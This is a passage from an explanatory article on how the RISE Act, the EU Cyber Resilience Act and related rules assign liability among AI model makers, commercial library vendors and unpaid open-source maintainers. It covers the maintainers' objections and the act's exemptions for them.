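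The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models, while professionals who use AI would keep their existing duties. In VentureBeat's example, a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it remains liable to the client. That rule is reasonable when the professional can realistically find the mistake, but it would be much harsher on a shop owner who cannot read code.

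The table shows how these rules treat the people who build models and tools.

| Rule | Model or assistant maker | Company selling a linter or library | Unpaid maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covers assistants sold as products, but perhaps not a model from another supplier | Covers it | Exempt |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers it, but rarely for a data leak | Covers it, with the same limit | Exempt |
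| Secure by Design pledge | Voluntary | Voluntary | Aimed at companies |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Liable for unintended actions of frontier models | Outside the liability rule | Outside the liability rule |

### Why unpaid maintainers object

Maintainers of open-source software object to paying for mistakes in programs they have never seen. Thomas Depierre, a software engineer, argued this in a 2022 blog post, *I Am Not a Supplier*. Unlike suppliers, volunteers who publish code have no contract with their users and receive no money from them, and open-source licences typically say that the code comes without any warranty. If maintainers had to pay for misuse, many would probably stop publishing, which would hurt everyone who uses their work.

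The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Python language, raised a similar objection to an early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023. It warned that it could become liable for any product containing Python code, though it had earned nothing from those products.

The usual argument for holding maintainers responsible is that they control defaults that affect enormous numbers of programs. They may be able to prevent a mistake with one small change, as cURL's maintainers eventually did, while thousands of companies would each have to find it. That is a strong argument for making the change, but a weak one for making volunteers pay for the damage. Someone who earns nothing from a library can't pay for a leak, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give them time to redesign an API.

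The final Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers do not earn money from, and people who only contribute code to somebody else's project. Organisations that give such projects sustained support, which the act calls stewards, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, but the authorities cannot fine them.

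The companies that use the software must do most of the work. A manufacturer must vet the components it builds into a product, including free ones, for instance by checking whether they have known vulnerabilities and get regular security updates. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written for the component. These duties apply even if an AI assistant chose the component.

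The exemption has difficult boundaries. A maintainer who charges more for technical support than it costs to provide, or who accepts donations beyond the project's costs with the aim of making a profit, may count as commercial. But a large company can fund a free library without that funding alone making the library commercial, even though the company could easily afford the duties that the act spares volunteers.

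Sharing fixes also doesn't pay maintainers for the time they spend reviewing them, and changing an old default may require a redesign that breaks other people's programs. The companies that profit from a library could pay for that work. They include the makers of assistants, whose products can add the same library to thousands of projects without its maintainers knowing.
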